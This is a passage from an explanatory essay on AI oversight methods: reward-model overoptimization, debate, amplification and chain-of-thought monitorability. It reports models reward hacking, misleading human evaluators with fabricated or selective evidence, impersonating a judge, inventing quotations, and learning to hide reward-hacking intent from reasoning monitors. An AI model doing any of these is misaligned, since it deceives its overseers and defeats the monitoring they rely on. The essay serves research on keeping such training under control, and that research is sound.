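where $r$ is the overseer's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\tau$ sets the price. In Gao's experiments this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early. It gave no better quality at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

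Replacing the overseer during training looks more promising. If developers train a new reward model on fresh judgements at each of $k$ equal stages, the RL curve implies an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$ in the true score. With $\beta=0.2$ and $d=5$, four stages would add 1.4. This result assumes the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, and Gao's team derived it without testing it.

Random error alone can't explain why quality falls. Suppose an overseer's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, noise then accounts for half of the amount by which a plan's score exceeds the mean, but the plan with the higher score still has the higher expected quality. For quality to fall, there must be another kind of error, such as a rule that works for familiar plans and fails for strange ones. For example, an overseer that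 has learned that longer plans are usually more thorough might reward a lidar planner for writing hundreds of pointless pages.

The experiment did not include deliberate manipulation, because the models were too weak for it. Gao's team warned that their curves might not hold once models could do it. Byrnes fears planners that can manipulate deliberately, so the similarity between RL and best-of-n does little to answer his argument.

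### What a limited number of judgements can support

An overseer that has learned from few judgements can't reliably identify an exceptional plan, however many it sees. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, express this as an upper bound:

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\Delta(\pi)$ is the average true quality of the plans that $\pi$ chooses, minus the average quality of all possible plans.
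- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible plans.
- $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed from the original planner, which is assumed to know nothing about quality.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the overseer, each recording which of two plans is better.
- $p$ is the fraction of all possible plans that are relevant to the task at hand.

The bound assumes that the plans' true qualities are drawn independently from one normal distribution, and that whoever chose which pairs to compare did not know which plans were good or which the task would need.

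The proof has two parts. First, moving the output by $K$ nats can raise average quality by at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ plans, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The comparisons give no information about any other plan, so nobody who relies on them can do better on average than picking the best of those $2pM$.

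The table gives the bound for best-of-n. The last column assumes that there are 300 comparisons and that one in a hundred possible plans is relevant ($p=0.01$).

| Plans drafted | Divergence in nats | Largest gain with ample data | Largest gain with 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | $1.13\sigma$ | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 16 | 1.84 | $1.92\sigma$ | $1.92\sigma$ |
| 100 | 3.62 | $2.69\sigma$ | $1.97\sigma$ |
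| 1,000 | 5.91 | $3.44\sigma$ | $1.97\sigma$ |

With 300 comparisons, the limit stops rising at about 18 drafts. Going by Gao's curves, searching harder than that could make the chosen plan worse. A thousand times as many comparisons would only about double the limit, from $1.97\sigma$ to $4.17\sigma$.

The limit is the same whether developers use the overseer for labels, filtering or rewards, because the proof holds however the planner uses the comparisons. The limit is only a ceiling, so it doesn't restrict how bad a plan can be when the overseer is wrong.

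Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of $M$, treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained overseers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true quality that each could select. For the smallest overseer, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data strongly support slow growth but not the exact formula, although the square-root curve fit better for the larger overseers.

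The researchers replaced RL with an idealized version that reweights answers the original model had already written, so the test can't show what happens when RL finds plans that the original model would almost never propose. The assumption of a normal distribution could also fail for real projects, where one unusual idea for a sensor might be worth far more than such a distribution would predict.

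### An accurate overseer can be a slow teacher

Developers often judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs they rank in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on the ranking. RL also depends on how far apart the scores are.

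Suppose four lidar plans have true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the overseer scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. As a filter, this overseer picks the best plan every time. In the kind of RL described earlier, where each attempt's reward is compared with the average of the others, the best plan gets a weight of only 0.002. Training on the true qualities would give it 0.4, so the planner would learn about 200 times faster at this point. (Some training methods rescale the scores within each group, which would remove the difference in this small example.)

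The researchers proved more generally that the time RL needs to raise true quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the overseer's scores over answers the starting model gives. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate overseer can be arbitrarily slow in a simplified model where training adjusts the probability of each answer separately. In the same model, training can be faster with an overseer that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, provided that it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest.

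They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models and measured its true quality with a separate one. One of these overseers ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had been compressed into a narrow range. The model improved much more slowly with this overseer than with others that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, the model improved faster with one imperfect overseer than with the true score. With longer training, the gains from imperfect overseers levelled off sooner and could reverse.

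After one pass, the variance of an overseer's scores correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, while accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few overseers, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. Razin and colleagues say that more accurate reward models are usually harder to hack.

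An overseer that can't tell two plans apart should give them similar scores, which is useful when it works as a filter. But a developer who wants RL to work quickly has a reason to prefer an overseer that scores plans further apart, even if some of those scores are wrong.

An overseer's accuracy also depends on which answers it judges. A reward model trained only on an existing collection of answers ranked 76% of pairs from that collection correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the model being trained. Models trained with overseers that had this weakness learned poorly and tended to reward hack. Similarly, an overseer who judges engineers' lidar plans well may do much worse on an AI's plans, which keep changing during training.

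### Scoring each step of a mathematical solution

Mathematics was an early test for overseers that score steps, because people can check both the steps and the answer. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps and feedback on answers led to similar rates of wrong answers. Correct reasoning, however, required feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate that feedback. Their best methods cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

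For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps and trained a reward model on them. When this model was used to select one of 1,860 attempts at each problem, the selected solution was right 78.2% of the time. The figure was 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The step-level model's lead grew with the number of attempts. Step scoring succeeded here as a filter. The researchers did not use it as an RL reward to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

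DeepSeek tried step-level scoring as a reward while developing R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and gave it up. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. DeepSeek also reported that a learned step scorer inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer took more resources and complicated the process. It still thought such a scorer was good at picking the best of several finished answers, which makes this perhaps the clearest practical case of an overseer that was useful as a filter but not worth using as a reward.

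Part of the trouble may have been how training combined the scores. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng and colleagues argue that adding up step scores encourages a model to produce steps that score well, whether or not they help solve the problem. Suppose a correct solution has three steps scored 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. A useless solution with ten harmless steps scored 0.5 each would total 5. Under their alternative, a solution's value is its lowest step score, so the correct one wins, 0.9 to 0.5. Training with sums collapsed almost immediately, while training with the minimum did about as well as training on checked answers. Also checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems reduced reward hacking further.

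A lidar planner could exploit a sum of step scores in the same way by filling its plan with small steps that nobody would object to. MONA avoids this incentive because it never passes later scores back to earlier steps.

DeepSeek has also returned to learned judges. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained one model to find faults in whole proofs and used that model's verdicts to reward another model for writing proofs. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek used more computing power to check difficult proofs and retrained the judge on the results. This follows the same logic as Gao's suggestion of replacing the overseer in stages. The approach is easier in mathematics, where more checking usually settles whether a proof is right, than for a plan whose quality depends on suppliers and customers.

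Coding agents have less need for a learned step scorer, because developers can often reward them for passing automatic tests.

### When people are the overseers

The best-known experiment on people has since run into serious problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run it.

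| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate before RLHF | Human error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly became more correct. With the first reward in the table, people did worse than chance. They also accepted wrong answers more often, 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. The researchers saw arguments with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but were wrong.

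The programming result could have occurred without the model becoming persuasive. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. A model trained this way would do well with evaluators who rely on easy tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack, and that these bugs might account for much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table therefore aren't good evidence of RLHF's normal effect. At most, they suggest how badly people in a hurry can judge a model that has learned from a faulty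 reward.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider it clearly true in theory and say it has happened in practice.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF on four misleading habits: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. A supplier palters, for example, by saying that a laser passed all its tests when it was never given the important one. In a set of marketplace conversations, RLHF made all four more common. It also raised the share of answers that the evaluator rated perfect to more than 80%, a 48% increase, so a developer who watched only the ratings would have thought the model was improving.

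## Whether debate and amplification show the same differences

If it matters for safety whether an AI learned from examples or from rewards, the difference should also appear in other kinds of oversight. Amplification and debate are good tests because each has versions that train models differently. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by consulting copies of a model. In debate, two models argue before a judge, who decides which is right.

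### Two forms of amplification

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers questions with access to a model $M$. Suppose someone asks whether to remove the spinning mirror from a lidar sensor. The person asks one copy of $M$ how much money this would save and another what the sensor's range would then be. The first copy answers that it would save 40 dollars a unit. The second answers that the range might fall to 120 metres, though nobody has tested this. The person combines these answers and advises keeping the mirror until someone has tested the range.

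In imitative amplification, a new version of the model learns to give that final answer by itself. If $M_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, the next version minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)(Q)}\big[\log M_{n+1}(A\mid Q)\big].$$

This is the finetuning loss with the person's answers as the examples. After one perfect round, the model answers like a person helped by the original model. After two, it answers like a person who can consult two such people. If every question splits in two, after ten rounds the model gives the answer that $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ people would reach together, with the original model still handling the smallest questions. The ideal is an endless tree of people, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Reaching it exactly would take infinite data, model size and training time.

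Approval-based amplification keeps the person and the two subquestions but changes the target. The person uses the copies' answers to score whatever the new model proposes, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim M_{n+1}(\cdot\mid Q)}\big[s_n(Q,A)\big],$$

where $s_n(Q,A)$ is the score that $\mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$ gives to answer $A$. Suppose the person would give 0.7 to "Not until we've tested the range" and 0.9 to a long, confident case for removing the mirror, because neither they nor the copies can find the flaw in it. If the person would write such a case one time in fifty, so would a perfect imitator, while a model that maximizes approval would write it every time. In the next round that model answers the subquestions too, so the person has to judge with the help of a cost estimate and a range estimate that training has also shaped to please.

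The ideal of this second scheme is therefore a tree in which people alternate with models that maximize approval, which in general is different from HCH. Hubinger's safety argument for imitation is that HCH contains only people, whom developers can choose and instruct. He accepts that these people might still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. The argument doesn't apply to approval because half of that tree consists of models whose behaviour nobody has specified, each maximizing the approval of a different person with different helpers. Cutting off later rewards, as MONA does, wouldn't remove the problem, because the approval for an answer already arrives in a single step.

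Hubinger mentions that the two schemes could lead to the same result if the person decides on an answer before seeing the model's, then scores the model's answer by how close it is to their own. Training on that score could be RL and still lead to HCH, which suggests that the danger comes from what the score measures, not from RL itself. But the person has to read the model's answer to score it, and a persuasive answer could change what they count as close.

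Imitation has its own difficulties. One worry raised in an online discussion of the argument was that the amplified person might become too capable for the model to copy exactly. The model would then make errors, and an ordinary imitation loss doesn't distinguish the errors that matter from those that don't. Another worry was that people in the tree might be unable to solve hard problems without searching for the answer they would approve of most, which would reintroduce optimization for approval. Hubinger adds that a tree of people might lack flashes of insight. A model trained on approval could supply ideas that no person would have had, although some of them might sound excellent and only much later turn out to be useless.

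### Models that consult themselves

The recent methods closest to amplification use a model where amplification uses a person. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model handles a very long text by writing code to examine it and calling itself on pieces. The researchers mostly used frozen models this way, but they also collected 2,250 candidate runs by a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtered them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the runs they kept. The small model learned how to divide up a text and when to make these calls. This only loosely resembles imitative amplification, which would have trained the small model to give the final answer without the calls. The experiment also included no version trained on approval.

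Splitting up a task can also make answers worse. *DAR* (2026) tested the method on questions about applying rules. GPT-5.1 got 86.3% right on an airline task when it answered directly and 12.5% when it could call itself up to 50 times. On questions with only two possible answers, accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that deeper recursion led models to make redundant calls and lose track of the required format. These results are evidence against assuming that every extra layer of consultation brings a system closer to the ideal. They don't show that careful people would do as badly, because models chose how to split the tasks.

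### Debate with frozen debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training agents by self-play. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They could debate a lidar plan, for example. The person's verdict is the reward, so debate resembles approval-based amplification, but it adds the protection of an opponent who gains by exposing errors. The hope is that each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

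That hope applies to debaters that have been trained until neither can improve. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only at that stage. Its experiments, like several others, used models that were not trained to debate, as a first test that takes less compute.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates between frozen models on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations a program had verified. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model, which also couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive. Without help, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Debate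 raised these figures to 76% and 88%. The paper also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive.

Much of the benefit may have come from hiding the story from the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. When they couldn't see a source text, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics or logic, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Debaters won more often when the most persuasive of four arguments was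 picked, but judges didn't become noticeably more accurate. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign for training.

### Debaters trained to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train their debaters. They used questions from the same collection of stories and again hid the text from the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn. The researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end and scored the speech by the judge's average final confidence in its side.

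They trained on these scores with a variant of direct preference optimization, a simpler substitute for standard RL that makes a model favour the better of two texts. If one speech scored 0.1 higher than the other, the model learned to prefer it about 67% of the time. During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. A consultant trained the same way became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

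| Study | Debaters | Judge | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Frozen GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 arguments | Models | 76% | 54% |
| Khan and colleagues | Frozen GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 arguments | People | 88% | 78% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B at various stages of self-play training | Finetuned GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 68% |

The 76% and 77% figures don't show that selection and training work equally well, because the debaters differ greatly in size, only one of the judges had learned from earlier human verdicts, and the debates had different numbers of rounds. The trends within each study are better evidence, and in each, debaters who win more often help the judge more on this task.

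The Llama experiment also comes close to comparing imitation with approval, because the base model, judge and questions stayed the same. Training the debater to win debates, rather than only imitate them, made the judge's verdicts more accurate. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the imitator, while the trained consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself more. The gain in accuracy goes against a simple version of the view that training on a judge's verdicts makes them less reliable. But the debater trained only briefly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point, and verified quotations gave it an easy way to win honestly.

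Refutation seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 75% of the time when Arnesen and colleagues showed it two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, were as informative as two-turn debates.

### Frozen debaters in 2026

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the hidden text and let both sides choose their positions. One frozen model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other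 two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often when it had a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the results.

People may benefit from debate where weaker models don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. Among model judges that weren't prompted with a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. The improvement among people is encouraging, but 57.6% is still low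 for a choice between two answers.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters by full RL against a weaker judge. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition maths problems, and the smaller Flash Lite, with frozen weights, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that its answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

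Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments as though it were the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour didn't become established, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

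RL also overrode the instructions in the prompt, with both good and bad results. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. When they instead told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore this and solve the problems. A prompt that asks for honesty can do much to make a frozen debater honest, but after RL the reward matters more.

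The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They think debate training without such limits probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default, though a limit also stops a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in this setting, although replies had made no difference in Elasky's experiments with frozen debaters. In another team's 2026 experiment, the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to attack correct solutions with spurious objections.

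Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The higher peak is some evidence that the critic did more than slow learning, but it comes from only four debate runs and three baseline runs.

Selection among a frozen model's outputs can imitate part of this. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated which solutions would win as selection became stricter. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, much as RL did in the maths experiment. Adding a critic prevented this drop. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

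The Google DeepMind team reached the opposite conclusion on its maths problems. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers judged it essential to train both sides together. Best-of-n starts afresh on each question, whereas RL can teach a model a trick that works on any problem, such as impersonating the judge. When the DeepMind researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at maths. This could explain why only the RL runs needed a critic that kept learning, but the two teams also used different models, judges and tasks, and Arcadia's main results cover just 28 questions. Arcadia plans to compare its selection method with full training runs.

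## Whether reasoning stays readable under each kind of training

In most of the debates above, the judge saw only the arguments the models submitted. Someone who oversees an agent's plans can often see more, because today's reasoning models write a chain of thought before they act. Suppose the lidar agent proposes to email a supplier for a laser's test results. The email would be the same whether its purpose was to check that the laser is safe for eyes or to find a test lenient enough for an unsafe laser to pass, but the agent's reasoning might show which it was.

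According to the argument for small steps, long plans have to pass through text. Even if they do, the text helps an overseer only if it reflects what the agent goes on to do. Researchers call this monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. These can be forms of misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the agent used a hint. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a more capable monitor may be able to predict more from the same reasoning.

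### How OpenAI measures it

The study, by Melody Guan and colleagues, has 13 evaluations of three kinds. In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the agent's situation and check whether the monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed. For the lidar agent, they might add a note saying the boss likes one supplier. If the agent then chooses that supplier more often, the monitor should find signs of the note's influence in the reasoning.

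A process test uses a task that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict something the researchers can check reliably, such as whether a program cheated on its tests.

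The score is called g-mean². In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, it is a product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores $1\times 0=0$, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores $0.8\times 0.9=0.72$.

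Intervention tests need a correction, because the agent would sometimes have chosen the boss's favourite anyway. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the formula. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the agent chooses the favoured supplier when the note is present, and $b$ the share when it is absent. The note then explains a fraction $R=1-b/a$ of the choices the agent makes with the note present. If the monitor blames the note for a fraction $f$ of those choices, the score is

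$$\min\big(1,\ f/R\big)\times\sqrt{t_1\,t_0},$$

where $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the monitor's TNR with the note and without it.

If the agent chooses the supplier 60% of the time with the note and 20% without it, the note accounts for two-thirds of the choices made with it. A monitor that flags half of those choices gets credit for 75%, because half is 75% of two-thirds. If it also clears 90% of the other cases in both conditions, it scores about 0.68 (0.75 × 0.9).

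Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on the model misbehaving. They have a language model grade each chain of thought on legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). They intend it to check reasoning under normal conditions, as a complement to stress tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

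### Reinforcement learning, pretraining and run-time choices

In almost every setting that OpenAI tested, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. The main exception was a test of whether models bend ethical judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low. This is worrying for plan supervision, because an agent's desire to please its overseer is one of the things the overseer most needs to notice.

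RL could plausibly have kept reasoning readable or made it less so. RL searches for reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, and if nobody scores the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to disguise it. But limits on length encourage a model to write less, and random drift during training could make the text less informative. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest RL runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues from training runs on smaller models that RL with automatic checks can improve monitorability without anyone aiming for it. OpenAI warns that it has data from only two runs, and that much larger ones might still reduce monitorability.

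To study pretraining, OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave each one RL on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and tested it at several levels of reasoning effort. A bigger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen where nobody can read it. But a small model may reason too poorly in words for those words to be informative. OpenAI therefore had to compare models at the same level of ability.

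At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A company that planned to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at high effort, which would be much easier to monitor but slightly less able and would need more computing. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax. It is a form of alignment tax, but far milder than the one Byrnes expects from supervising plans. The estimate is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The ability tests also resembled the training tasks, and the smaller models might lose more ability on unfamiliar work.

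Longer reasoning generally made models more monitorable, though length itself may not be the reason. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran OpenAI's monitorability tests on a version of Google's Gemma that fills in a block of text at a time instead of writing token by token. This model's reasoning was shorter than ordinary Gemma's on every test, but it was about as monitorable. This may be partly because it still writes the blocks one after another, so a long chain of thought still builds up in order.

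Training can't make a frozen model in a scaffold more or less readable, but the program around it can raise the reasoning effort, use a stronger monitor or give the monitor more time to think. It can also ask follow-up questions after the agent has answered, such as whether it used a hint. OpenAI found that these questions helped, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answer to the follow-up and not the reasoning before it. OpenAI concludes that models are "not forthcoming in their answers to the user" but reveal more while thinking. It tried only a few kinds of question and calls these results preliminary. A lidar overseer can ask follow-up questions only when a plan looks suspicious, which takes less compute than running every step at high effort.

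### When training scores the reasoning

An overseer who can see bad intentions in a chain of thought could penalize them during training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on agents that wrote code. Each agent had to make all the tests pass in a partly finished repository. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions was very good at noticing attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent discovered two such hacks that worked in nearly every environment.

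The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay about the result, quotes their conclusion that training the reasoning to meet a criterion, such as not considering reward hacks, may improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all the misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent". They advised developers of leading models not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought.

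Used only as a gate, the same monitor could have caught hacks without teaching the model to hide them.

That advice turned out to be hard to follow. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models that grade attempts during RL had been able to read the chains of thought of the models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects such exposure and using it to check past training runs.

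Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error.

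OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the two main pieces of evidence: graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the g-mean² score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

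Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for either measurement to detect. OpenAI had compared graders that were shown the reasoning with graders that weren't, but the two groups' prompts also differed slightly in other ways. If those other differences alone made graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison couldn't rule out a further 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning.

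An effect that small could still matter, because companies run RL on an enormous scale. Redwood assumes that, at small learning rates, the effects add up roughly linearly. If the reasoning's effect on rewards is a ten-thousandth the size of the total variation in rewards, a billion attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 100,000 attempts scored on reasoning alone. OpenAI doesn't publish how much RL it does, so outsiders can't complete the calculation.

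Redwood gives an example that fits all the public evidence. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalized it each time, that would affect 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's post says 150, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn not to mention such wishes while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and its monitorability score would not change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

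In this example, an overseer who read the reasoning behind a harmful plan would probably still see the harm coming, but the developers would lose early evidence that the model had goals it shouldn't have. Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI had also found in experiments that larger amounts of such training didn't change several features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood found the experiments convincing for those features, but pointed out that a rare confession might disappear faster than a confident tone.

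### Google's accident

Google's accident had a clearer effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

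During training, the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggested hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

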